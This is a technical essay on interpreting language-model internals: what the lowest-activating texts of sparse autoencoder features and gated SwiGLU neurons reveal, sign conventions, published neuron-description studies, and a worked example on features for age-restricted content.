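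The encoder ranking shows which texts are furthest from activating the feature, and the decoder ranking shows which texts have vectors that point away from what the feature adds to the reconstruction. There is more reason to use the decoder ranking when looking for opposite concepts, because it would reveal an antipodal pair, meaning two features with nearly opposite decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams's results also support this choice. Features that were often strongly active together tended to have positively aligned decoder directions, even though their encoder overlaps were near zero, so texts on related topics should tend to have higher projections onto the decoder direction. But the decoder ranking has the same basic weakness as the encoder ranking, because a strong unrelated feature with a slight negative overlap can still put a text last.

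### Tokens with long vectors

Both rankings also depend on the length of the activation vector. For the encoder,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two vectors. If $\mathbf{x}$ doubles in length, the dot product doubles too, although the direction of the vector is the same.

In many language models, the first token of a text has a vector many times longer than the others, so it can have the lowest score on a feature it is almost unrelated to. Suppose the encoder vector has a length of 1 and the bias is −1. An ordinary token with a length of 100 and a cosine of −0.05 with the encoder vector scores −6. A first token with a length of 2,000 scores −21 with a cosine of only −0.01, which is close to perpendicular. It would also score lowest on every other feature with which it has a slightly negative cosine, which could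 be around half of them.

The first token's vector doesn't depend on the text after it, so the excerpts may cover unrelated subjects and share only the position of their lowest token. If every text starts with the same special marker, that marker has the same vector each time and all the texts tie for last place. Leaving out the first token avoids this, though a few tokens elsewhere, such as some punctuation marks, can also have long vectors. A quick check is whether the same excerpts are at the bottom for many unrelated features.

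Whether the problem arises depends on how researchers scale the vectors before encoding them. Gao and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, which removes the problem. Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by a single constant, so a vector that was 20 times longer than average remains so.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) examines the same problem at the top of the scale. It uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number for each token. Tokens with long vectors take up many of the available places whatever their content. The paper argues that the model doesn't use this length, because it normalises its vectors before each layer's computations. The paper's alternative SAE computes its scores from a learned mixture of cosine similarity and length. Training could have returned to the ordinary dot product but never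 did. Sorting a bottom list by cosine similarity is a simple way to see how much of its order comes from length alone.

### The shape of the inactive region

Whether a low score measures how far a feature is from being active, as assumed so far, depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type assumes a particular shape for the concepts it can find. The paper looks at each feature's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the feature is active.

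For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A feature can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. The pre-activation measures how far a vector lies from the boundary, so a vector at −7 is further away than one at −1. But the condition for an exact match concerns only which side a vector is on, so vectors far away on the inactive side need not have anything in common.

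TopK is based instead on the assumption that concepts differ by angle and that each needs the same number of features. Only the features with the $k$ largest pre-activations are active on each token, so the cut-off, which is the smallest of those $k$ values, varies from token to token. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 3 on a token where the cut-off is 10, and a pre-activation of −1 on another where the cut-off is 2. It misses the cut-off by 7 on the first token and by 3 on the second, so the second is closer to activating the feature despite its lower pre-activation. A bottom list for a TopK SAE should therefore be labelled to show whether tokens are ranked by pre-activation or by the gap to the cut-off.

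Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on synthetic data and real activations, and found that SAEs miss concepts that do not fit them. One difficult case they mention is the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. If the days are seven equally spaced points and an encoder vector points at Monday, Thursday and Friday are both 154 degrees away, with a cosine of −0.9. Texts about those two days would then have the lowest scores of any texts about days of the week. They would share a coherent theme that reflects how the model represents days, but labeling the feature "Monday as opposed to Thursday and Friday" would still be wrong, because every other day also has two days farthest from it on the circle.

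### Published evidence

No published study appears to have sorted a large corpus by the pre-activations of standard SAE features, read the lowest-ranked texts, and measured how often they share a theme. So the claims above about what bottom lists contain rest mainly on the algebra and on what is known about encoder vectors.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), which tested whether an adjective only adds features to a noun or also removes some. The researchers built 200 sequences such as "This is a yellow shovel," with up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared the features active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, adding adjectives typically made between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's original features inactive.

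Bolik and colleagues then examined the pre-activations of the lost features, mainly in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. They counted a value as near zero if it was no further from zero than the feature's JumpReLU threshold, and as negative if it was below that range. Among lost features that had been active earlier in the model's computation, about 80 percent were near zero on the noun and only a few were negative. So features usually switch off because they lose support, and only occasionally because something pushes them far below zero. However, the researchers made small changes to short sentences and did not search a corpus for the lowest scores. They interpret strongly negative values as suppression, but an unrelated feature with a negative overlap could also produce a negative sum.

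There is also indirect evidence that pre-activations are useful. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, Gao and colleagues searched for the single feature whose pre-activation best predicted the answer. The best features did better than individual entries of the raw activation vector. The researchers used the full range of values, including negative ones, but did not test whether the negative values improved the predictions. A feature that was positive for one answer and negative for the other would do well even if the order of its negative values were meaningless.

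Even if most bottom lists had a clear theme, this would be weak evidence that the negative side of a feature has a meaning. The lowest texts for an encoder vector $\mathbf{w}$ are the highest texts for the reversed vector $-\mathbf{w}$, which training never selected as a feature. Vectors that training did not select can also look interpretable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) constrained either the feature directions or the activation patterns of SAEs to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A fair test would therefore compare bottom lists with the top lists of random directions, using the same corpus and leaving out tokens with unusually long vectors.

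## Gated neurons: positive and negative activations read separately

Later layers of a language model use a gated neuron's strongly negative activations just as they use its positive ones. Training therefore shapes both ends of the neuron's scale, and the texts with its lowest activations can show something the model relies on. In a standard SAE feature, by contrast, training does not order the values below zero.

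### How a gate gives a neuron two strong ends

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models build their MLP layers from gated neurons, in a design that goes by the name SwiGLU. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, the gate weights and the up weights, and one set of output weights, the down weights. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, give the formula for a whole layer. For one neuron and an input vector $\mathbf{x}$, it comes to

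$$g = \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x}, \qquad u = \mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\cdot\mathbf{x}, \qquad a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds $a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{down}}$ to the output of the layer. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU:

$$\text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

The gate's activation function is almost equal to $g$ when $g is large and positive, and almost zero when $g$ is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. A positive $g$ therefore lets $u$ through, while a negative $g$ mostly blocks it. Since $u$ can have either sign, the neuron can have a strong positive or negative activation when $g$ is positive.

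| Gate $g$ | SiLU($g$) | Up $u$ | Activation $a$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 3.93 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −4 | −0.07 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −3 | 0.2 |

Gemma models use GELU instead of SiLU, but the curves have nearly the same shape and the pattern is the same. Older designs such as GPT-2 and Pythia have no separate gate. Their neurons compute GELU($\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$), which never falls below about −0.17, so one can sort texts by a GPT-2 neuron's lowest activations, but none of the activations will be strongly negative.

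One might expect the texts at the two ends of a gated neuron to be opposites. In a signed SAE they would at least come from vectors that point in roughly opposite directions, because the encoder takes a single dot product. The geometry of a gated neuron is different, as Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out. When the gate is well open, SiLU($g$) is close to $g$, so the activation is close to the product $gu$. Any product of two numbers is also a difference of two squares:

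$$gu = p^2 - q^2, \qquad p = \frac{g+u}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{g-u}{2}$$

The number $p$ measures how far the input points along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}+\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$, and $q$ measures how far along $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$. When the gate is open, inputs with a large $p$ give strong positive activations and inputs with a large $q$ give strong negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski write the direction for negative activations with its sign reversed, which describes the same line. The dot product of the two directions is $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\|^2-\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\|^2$, so they are perpendicular if the gate and up weights have the same length. Shabalin and Piotrowski find them approximately perpendicular in real models.

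The two ends of a gated neuron respond to different but not opposite inputs, and the top-activating texts give little indication of what the bottom-activating texts will be. The outputs, however, point in exactly opposite directions, because the neuron adds a positive multiple of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{down}}$ at one end and a negative multiple at the other.

Suppose that $p$ is large on French cooking and $q$ is large on tax law. The neuron is then strongly positive on recipes for coq au vin and strongly negative on guides to deductible expenses. With the same weights, we could describe it as two unrelated detectors that share an output vector, or as a gate that opens on either topic and up weights that distinguish the two. The second description would sound more natural if $p$ and $q$ stood for hot and cold weather, because the gate would detect weather and the up weights would distinguish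 hot from cold. The formula allows both kinds of neuron, so we can only tell which kind a given neuron is by reading the texts.

The formula also shows which texts will appear at neither end of the ranking. An article on the taxation of French restaurants might have $p = q = 4$, giving a gate of 8 and an up value of 0. Its activation is zero, although it contains plenty of both things the neuron responds to. Such an article is the counterpart of a maximally tense image in a vision model.

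### Small activations from a closed gate

A negative gate value leaves an activation near zero, and Kong and colleagues tested whether the model still uses such activations. (In SwiGLU models, the "pre-activations" in their title are the $g$ values in the formula above.) They picked out neurons whose $g$ values over ordinary text are distributed very differently from a bell curve. Such neurons tend to have very different $g$ values for nearly identical inputs. In the most unusual 1 percent of neurons in each layer, they replaced every negative $g$ with zero. This makes the activation exactly zero when the gate is closed and changes nothing when it is open.

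Extending this change to 2 percent of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, making them much worse at predicting text, and 5 percent was enough to double that of Qwen3 8B. The 1 percent change also caused large drops on two grammar tests, which check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Kong and colleagues then made the same change to the least unusual neurons, adding more until perplexity had risen by the same amount. This took between 20 and 50 percent of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model, and left grammar largely intact. In Llama, however, changing the least unusual neurons did more harm on eight tests of science, reading and common sense, raising the average error by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the unusual neurons.

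Kong and colleagues report further controls that support the view that the sign of the negative $g$ values matters, not just their size. However, this evidence concerns the sign of the gate value, not the sign of the activation. When the gate is closed, the activation has the opposite sign to $u$, so these small activations lie on both sides of zero, in the middle of the ranking, where neither a top list nor a bottom list would include them.

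### Which end is negative is a convention

Suppose someone takes a single neuron and reverses the sign of all its up weights and all its down weights. The value of $u$ becomes $-u$, the activation becomes $-a$, and the neuron's contribution to the layer is

$$(-a)(-\mathbf{w}_{\text{down}}) = a\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{down}}$$

which is what it was before. The altered model gives exactly the same output on every text, but the neuron's top-activating examples have become its bottom-activating examples. The same trick does not work on the gate weights, because SiLU($-g$) is not equal to $-$SiLU($g$).

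One can flip each neuron independently. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so $2^{458{,}752}$ versions of it behave identically and differ only in which ends are negative. Training normally starts from random weights that are as likely to be positive as negative, so either end of a neuron is equally likely to turn out negative. A general rule such as "the negative end holds what the neuron is against" therefore can't be right for gated neurons. If it held for a neuron, it would fail for the flipped version, which has the same effect on the model's output.

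A flip does not change which texts appear together at one end, how large their activations are in magnitude, or what the neuron adds to the model's output on those texts. If a neuron has French cooking at its positive end and adds the direction for "butter" on those texts, the flipped neuron has French cooking at its negative end and still adds the direction for "butter". This does not hold for a standard SAE feature. Reversing both its encoder and its decoder would make it active on different texts, because the ReLU would discard the values it used to keep.

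Some methods give the same answer whichever way round a neuron is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons responsible for particular behaviours, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. In the simplest version of their method, a neuron's score is its activation multiplied by a gradient, which estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would rise if the activation rose:

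$$\text{score}(a) = a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Flipping the neuron's sign reverses the sign of both factors in the score, so the score stays the same. A strongly negative activation can therefore get a high positive score if raising it towards zero would weaken the right answer. About 100 neurons found this way were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B made its verbs agree with their subjects. This work helped revive interest in neurons, which many researchers had abandoned in favour of SAE features.

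### Describing each pole separately

A neuron's positive and negative activations respond to different inputs, so it makes sense to interpret each sign separately. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce did this for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations as separate sets of examples, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write descriptions for each sign. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

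If they had pooled the two sets, the describing model would have had to cover both coq au vin and deductible expenses with one phrase. It would probably have written a vague description or one that fit only half the examples. Someone judging the neuron by that description could conclude that it had no clear meaning, even if its positive and negative activations each had one.

Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend the same approach. They also compared poles with the features of transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output vector from its input vector. Like an SAE, it uses a few active features, whose activations are never negative. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many features whose input and output directions closely matched those of a single neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the models, these features accounted for 38 to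 83 percent of all feature activations.

In a transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, most matched neurons had about two features, one for each sign. This fits the idea that the two signs are separate units, but it isn't strong evidence that they have different meanings. A transcoder feature can add its output direction but not subtract it, so a neuron that activates strongly with both signs needs two features whether or not the signs differ in meaning.

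Gemma 3 4B provides more direct evidence that a negative pole can have a specific function. The model tracks how many characters it has written since the last line break, which helps it predict where a line will end. In layer 20, the negative pole of neuron 4858 is most active at a particular position in the line, and a transcoder feature's activation varies with position in almost the same way. The positive poles of neurons 5521 and 2796 are also most active at particular positions. The negative pole behaves like the positive ones, as one would expect if the sign is a convention.

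Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how easily an automated judge could distinguish a unit's examples, scoring each pole of a neuron separately. Poles scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. So the interpretable part of a pole is mainly its extreme, which is the part a top or bottom list shows.

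### How many poles have one main job?

The best-known estimate comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability research company Goodfire. In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

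The number depends on what is counted and on the standard for "one job". The estimate counts poles, so a neuron that responds to French cooking at one end and tax law at the other counts as two successes. It would be a failure in a count of whole neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each end, and many of those would still have two jobs in total.

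Counting poles is still reasonable, because a pole is the closest thing in a gated model to a neuron in an older one. Cammarata compares the estimate with two results from 2023. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Neither study's model had gated neurons, so each neuron had only one strong end. Splitting neurons by sign therefore does not explain the gap between 1.7 and 90 percent. Better tools, different models and a different standard of judgement may contribute.

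Cammarata acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the standard used to judge activations. One source of uncertainty is whether to include weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines, so including those activations raises the count of "related things". Another source is the tool that inspects the examples. It used only the preceding text, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by strong activations.

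It can be unclear whether a neuron's related uses count as one job. Cammarata argues that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", in which a new use branches off from an old one. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only the finished neuron's examples might count two jobs, while someone who had followed it through training might count one. The 90 percent figure is best read as an informed judgement about the strongest activations in one model. It applies equally to negative and positive poles, and would be hard to reach if one sign were mostly noise.

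### Sparsity and prediction tests

Cammarata's colleagues published a more technical companion study in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It defines a neuron as one unit in the middle of an MLP, with its activation measured after the SiLU step. It defines a neuron's meaning by its role in the model's computation, that is, which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and treats the texts that activate it as secondary. Groups of similar roles are the neuron's "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

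They tested how many activations a model needs by setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero on each pass through the model. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The model therefore relies on the negative end of a gated neuron's range, specifically the lowest few percent of its values.

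Weak activations still mattered for reasoning. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning with what they call "double-negative" activations. A double negative occurs when the gate and up values in the SwiGLU formula are both negative, which makes the activation positive. The activation is usually small, like the 0.2 in the table above, but it can be larger if the up value $u$ is far below zero. For example, a gate of −1.3 and an up value of −20 give an activation of about 5.6.

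An input with gate value $g = 4$ and up value $u = 3$ gives a positive activation, and so does one with $g = -4$ and $u = -3$, even though the two point in opposite directions along the neuron's two sets of weights. The positive pole can therefore include a few texts that have little in common with its strongest examples. The same can happen at the negative pole with inputs where the gate value is negative and the up value is positive. Recording $g$ and $u$ along with the activation would show which examples had an open gate.

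Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested them in several ways:

- Detection: a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a judge model guessed the neuron's activation on each token from the description. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting in the guessed values undid 73 percent of the damage that was possible to undo. This applies only to strong activations.
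- Input synthesis: the descriptions made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the strictest of these tests about sign. A guess with the right size but the wrong sign would add the opposite of the neuron's normal output and make the damage worse. Detection is much less strict, because random text rarely resembles the examples at either end. A description could pass by naming a topic common to both ends, such as weather, without saying which kind of weather goes with which sign.

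### The neuron that adds "John"

A description of when a neuron fires can miss what the neuron does, and the sign of its activation is one reason to check. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to help the model answer two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

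The neuron's gate is open only when the up value is negative, so its strong activations are all negative. These add a positive multiple of $-\mathbf{w}$ to the model's vector, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the neuron's output vector. Any positive activations come from a closed gate. A researcher who sorted examples from the highest activation down, as is usual, would get a list of closed-gate examples and miss the neuron's main function. Someone who looked up the words that $\mathbf{w}$ promotes without reversing the sign would also get the neuron's effect backwards.

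The automated description of this neuron, from the Transluce database, does not mention John. The database covers both signs, so the omission may not be due to sign alone. Its descriptions are about the texts that activate a neuron, and a passage about password cracking has little in common with one about the Gospels except the word that should come next. Shone and Dunlap similarly argue that neurons look more confusing from their inputs than from their outputs, and they interpret the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens.

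In their main measurement, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's two poles could still have unrelated meanings, because its activation has a single sign on any one token, so it adds a multiple of either $\mathbf{w}$ or $-\mathbf{w}$. For example, a neuron could add "John" on some texts and an unrelated concept on others, while adding only one concept each time.

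In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed direction that the model adds in certain contexts. They found that these directions steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Researchers can use the sign of the strong activations to decide whether to add or subtract the direction. For neuron 2760, steering towards "John" would mean adding $-\mathbf{w}$.

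### Replies to the neuron studies

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong on November 28, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether those figures hold more widely. inneratom-ai applied the same limit, a 2.9 percent rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep on every token.

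Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models without experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. The model that Tigges and colleagues used also needed a larger share than their headline figure, because they had left one expert, which is active on every token, out of the test. With that expert counted, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons.

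This reply ranks by strength, which treats −11.8 and 11.8 alike, so its results do not bear directly on sign. They do limit how much of a model we can expect to explain from the two ends of each neuron. A neuron is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd on 6 percent of tokens, so on an average token about 6 percent of neurons are at one of their extremes. Keeping the Gemma 3 models within the limit took three to six times that share. Many of the neurons required must therefore have had more moderate activations, which top and bottom lists leave out and which Shabalin and Piotrowski found harder to interpret.

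Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but according to the same reply, much of this selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models came from how the model sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. The check did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. A study that tests Cammarata's 90 percent figure by labelling poles would give more direct evidence on whether negative poles are interpretable, but it was still to come at the end of November.

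Another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 14, 2026), argues that explanations matter most when they predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of documents behind Goodfire's results matters a great deal. The post proposes tests on gibberish, prompts with new patterns the model must learn on the spot, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely.

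The post does not discuss sign, but its argument applies to each pole separately. Since the two poles respond to nearly perpendicular inputs, a corpus can contain plenty of text for one and almost none for the other. Suppose a neuron's negative pole responds to attempts to bypass safety training or, as one neuron's does, to age-restricted content. If someone filtered such text out of the corpus, the neuron would look one-sided. Its 3rd percentile would be close to zero, and its lowest-scoring excerpts would be weak closed-gate cases, so a description of its negative pole would describe those cases.

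## Age-restricted content at the negative end

In an invented example, a gated neuron's most negative activations are mainly on adult and age-restricted material, and its most positive ones are on warnings about such material. Someone who saw only these examples might take the minus sign to mean that the model treats the material as forbidden.

The sign is no evidence of that. A gated neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, and which end is negative is a convention. What needs explaining is why these texts appear together. There are at least four possibilities:

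- The neuron contrasts two stances towards one subject.
- The neuron has two separate jobs, one on each sign.
- The corpus repeats the same website boilerplate many times, and the neuron responds to that wording.
- A strong signal for something unrelated overlaps with the neuron's weights.

### One subject, two stances

Suppose two coordinates describe a text. The first measures how much the text concerns adult material. The second measures its stance, positive for warning about something and negative for presenting it. A warning about adult content is at (5, 2), adult content itself is at (5, −2), and a recipe is at (0, 0). The invented scores below also include a warning about a wet floor, at (0, 2).

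| Text | Stance axis | Warning direction | Gated neuron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning about adult content | 2 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Adult content | −2 | 3.9 | −9.9 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning about a wet floor | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |

Adult content and warnings about it are at opposite ends of the stance axis, with the recipe between them. Both ends share a subject, so a bottom list full of adult content would not mean that the unit is unrelated to that subject.

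The "warning direction" column shows a one-sided feature that points along the vector for warnings about adult content. Its score for adult content is

$$\frac{5\cdot 5 + 2\cdot(-2)}{\sqrt{5^2+2^2}} = \frac{21}{5.39} \approx 3.9$$

which is close to the 5.4 for the warnings themselves, because the two texts have so much subject in common. Recipes are at the bottom. A bias of −4.5 would make the feature active on the warnings, at 0.9, and inactive on adult content, at −0.6, but recipes would still be far lower, at −4.5. A standard SAE feature for such warnings would therefore not normally have adult content among its bottom-activating examples. It could if its encoder vector gave stance more than 2.5 times the weight of subject, which might happen if training had to keep the feature from activating on adult content. With encoder weights of (1, 4), for instance, the warnings score 13, recipes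 0 and adult content −3, before any bias.

In the last column, the gate value is the subject coordinate and the up value is the stance. This neuron does not activate on the wet-floor warning, whereas the plain stance axis ranks it level with warnings about adult content. A unit that measured only stance would have warnings of every kind among its top examples. The gated version better matches the neuron described at the start, whose top examples are specifically warnings about adult material. Under the gated version, neutral text on the subject, such as a news report on how film ratings work, would be at (5, 0). Its activation would be zero, like that of a recipe, but its gate would be open.

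### How SAE features divide the subject

In the example, the vectors for adult content and for warnings about it are about 44 degrees apart. An SAE with one-sided features would probably give each its own feature instead of putting them at opposite ends of one. Public SAEs do separate them. One SAE for layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 131,000 features, has a feature that Neuronpedia labels as adult themes or content warnings, another for age restrictions and a third for pornography. Each is active on only 0.002 or 0.003 percent of tokens.

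The table gives shortened labels for twelve related features on Neuronpedia. A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active.

| Feature | Model and layer | Density | Among its top output tokens | Theme in negative logits |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Age restrictions and eligibility | Llama 3.1 8B, 18 | 0.056% | adult, adults, age | None |
| Ratings and young audiences | Llama 3.1 8B, 18 | 0.190% | violence, content, adult | None |
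| Age restrictions and requirements | Llama 3.1 8B, 26 | 0.050% | age, legal, minors, consent | None |
| Adult entertainment | Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | 0.010% | Playboy, Bunny, Hugh | None |
| "For all ages" | Llama 3.3 70B, 50 | 0.062% | audiences, PG, younger | None |
| Age restrictions | Gemma 2 2B, 10 | 0.972% | "adult" in several languages | Partial: weak, small, lesser |
| Age restrictions and parental consent | Gemma 2 2B, 17 | 0.167% | underage, age, mature | None |
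| Age groups and eligibility | Gemma 2 2B, 25 | 0.240% | age, ages, years | None, mostly code |
| Explicit sexual content | Gemma 2 9B, 12 | 0.581% | anatomical terms | None |
| Under or over eighteen | Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 0.189% | "age" in several languages | Clear: young, younger, older |
| Age restrictions and consent law | GPT-2 small, 8 | 2.451% | puberty, marry, married | None |
| Adult entertainment | Pythia-70M, 1 | 1.907% | porn, sex, erotic | None |

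Some of these labels fit poorly. The feature labelled "adult entertainment" in Llama 3.1 8B seems to be mostly about *Playboy*. The GPT-2 feature is active on about one token in 40, far more than the share of web text that plausibly concerns age restrictions and consent law, so its label probably describes only its strongest examples. Densities come from different corpora, and SAEs differ in how many features they allow to be active at once, so a higher density does not mean that the topic is more important in that model.

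The under-or-over-eighteen feature has the clearest theme in its negative logits. It makes "younger", "young" and "youthful" less likely, along with Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese words for "young". It also makes "older" less likely, so the feature is not contrasting youth with age. A more likely reason is grammatical. In a phrase such as "under the age of 18", the noun "age" follows "the", and an adjective would not fit there. A feature for young people and animals in Llama 3.3 70B may work similarly, since it promotes "girl" and "woman" and slightly suppresses "youthful", "older" and "senior".

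None of the twelve features promotes words for adult content while suppressing words of warning, or the reverse. The Gemma 2 2B feature at layer 10 comes closest to a contrast in meaning. It promotes "adult", and five of its ten negative logits are words or word fragments meaning weak, small, lesser or modest.

The lack of a theme means little for the three features in the larger Llama SAE, because most of their positive logits are unreadable too. Negative logits are also no substitute for low-scoring text, which the feature pages do not seem to offer. Neuronpedia's description of the pages mentions top activations, top logits and activation density, but not bottom-activating text.

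*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes two ways that several features can represent one subject. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which together cover roughly the same texts and barely overlap with each other. A feature family is a group of features that tend to activate together and may represent different aspects of one concept. Features for age limits and for pornography could be related in either way. Finding out would require measuring how often they activate on the same tokens, since two features can often activate on the same web page without ever activating on the same token.

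### Two jobs on two signs

A neuron can also respond to unrelated kinds of text at its positive and negative ends. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes one such neuron by breaking its weight vectors into "channels", components that each relate to a small group of words. The neuron's activation is 2.76 on code with comparison and negation operators and 2.74 on a formal text about subtraction. It is −4.53 on a sentence saying that something "wasn't until 1817" and −3.49 on one containing "for many years".

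The weights suggest that negation isn't a common theme linking the bottom examples to the minus signs at the positive end, even though "wasn't" is a negation. One channel of the gate weights detects contexts involving negation or polarity, but a different channel, related to the word "until", opens the gate on all the bottom examples. The phrase "for many years" also contains no negation.

The same analysis could help explain the age-restricted cluster. If the neuron contrasts two stances on one subject, the same channel for that subject should open the gate at both ends, and the up weights should distinguish warnings from the material itself. If the neuron serves two separate functions, different channels should open the gate, perhaps one for the language of official notices and one for sexual vocabulary. An open gate at both ends would not distinguish these explanations, because nearly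 all strong activations need one.

A simpler check is to test neutral texts, which needs no analysis of weights. The news report on film ratings should open the gate of a neuron that contrasts stances, but it may leave the gate closed in a neuron that responds separately to official notices and sexual vocabulary. The results could still be mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's broader activations can form several coherent clusters, so even activations of the same sign may respond to more than one kind of text.

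The topic of the examples cannot show whether the feature's two ends form a contrast or have separate roles. Warnings and adult content share a subject, unlike subtraction and the word "until", so a contrast is a natural first guess. But they would also share a subject if the model had learned the two roles separately from the same websites.

### Repeated website boilerplate

Adult websites repeat a lot of text, including age checks, disclaimers, tags and lists of links. Removing near-duplicates from the examples does not remove all of this, because two pages can have the same disclaimer and otherwise different text. A bottom list might then look like a collection of adult material even though the neuron is responding to the pages' format.

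A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a feature for age verification and "18 or older" disclaimers, which is active on 0.004 percent of tokens. The SAE has separate features for content warnings, the adult entertainment industry, pornography and references to minors.

A language model labeling a feature can confuse the subject of the text with its boilerplate. On Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash described another feature of this SAE as "pornography", while o4-mini described it as a detector of fragments of web addresses. A feature in layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B also has two labels, one for explicit adult content and another for website text, spam and marketing. For each feature, both labels could fit the top examples if many of those came from adult websites, and only examples that fit just one label would show which is right.

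*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how finely an SAE can divide this material. It interprets 309 features related to pornography, from SAEs trained on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For one of those layers, the labels include content ratings, tags, titles, platforms and patterns in web addresses. The SAEs were trained on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, so an SAE trained on ordinary text would probably have far fewer such features. The labels are also imprecise. In the setting that produced the most safety-related features, activations predicted from the labels had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones.

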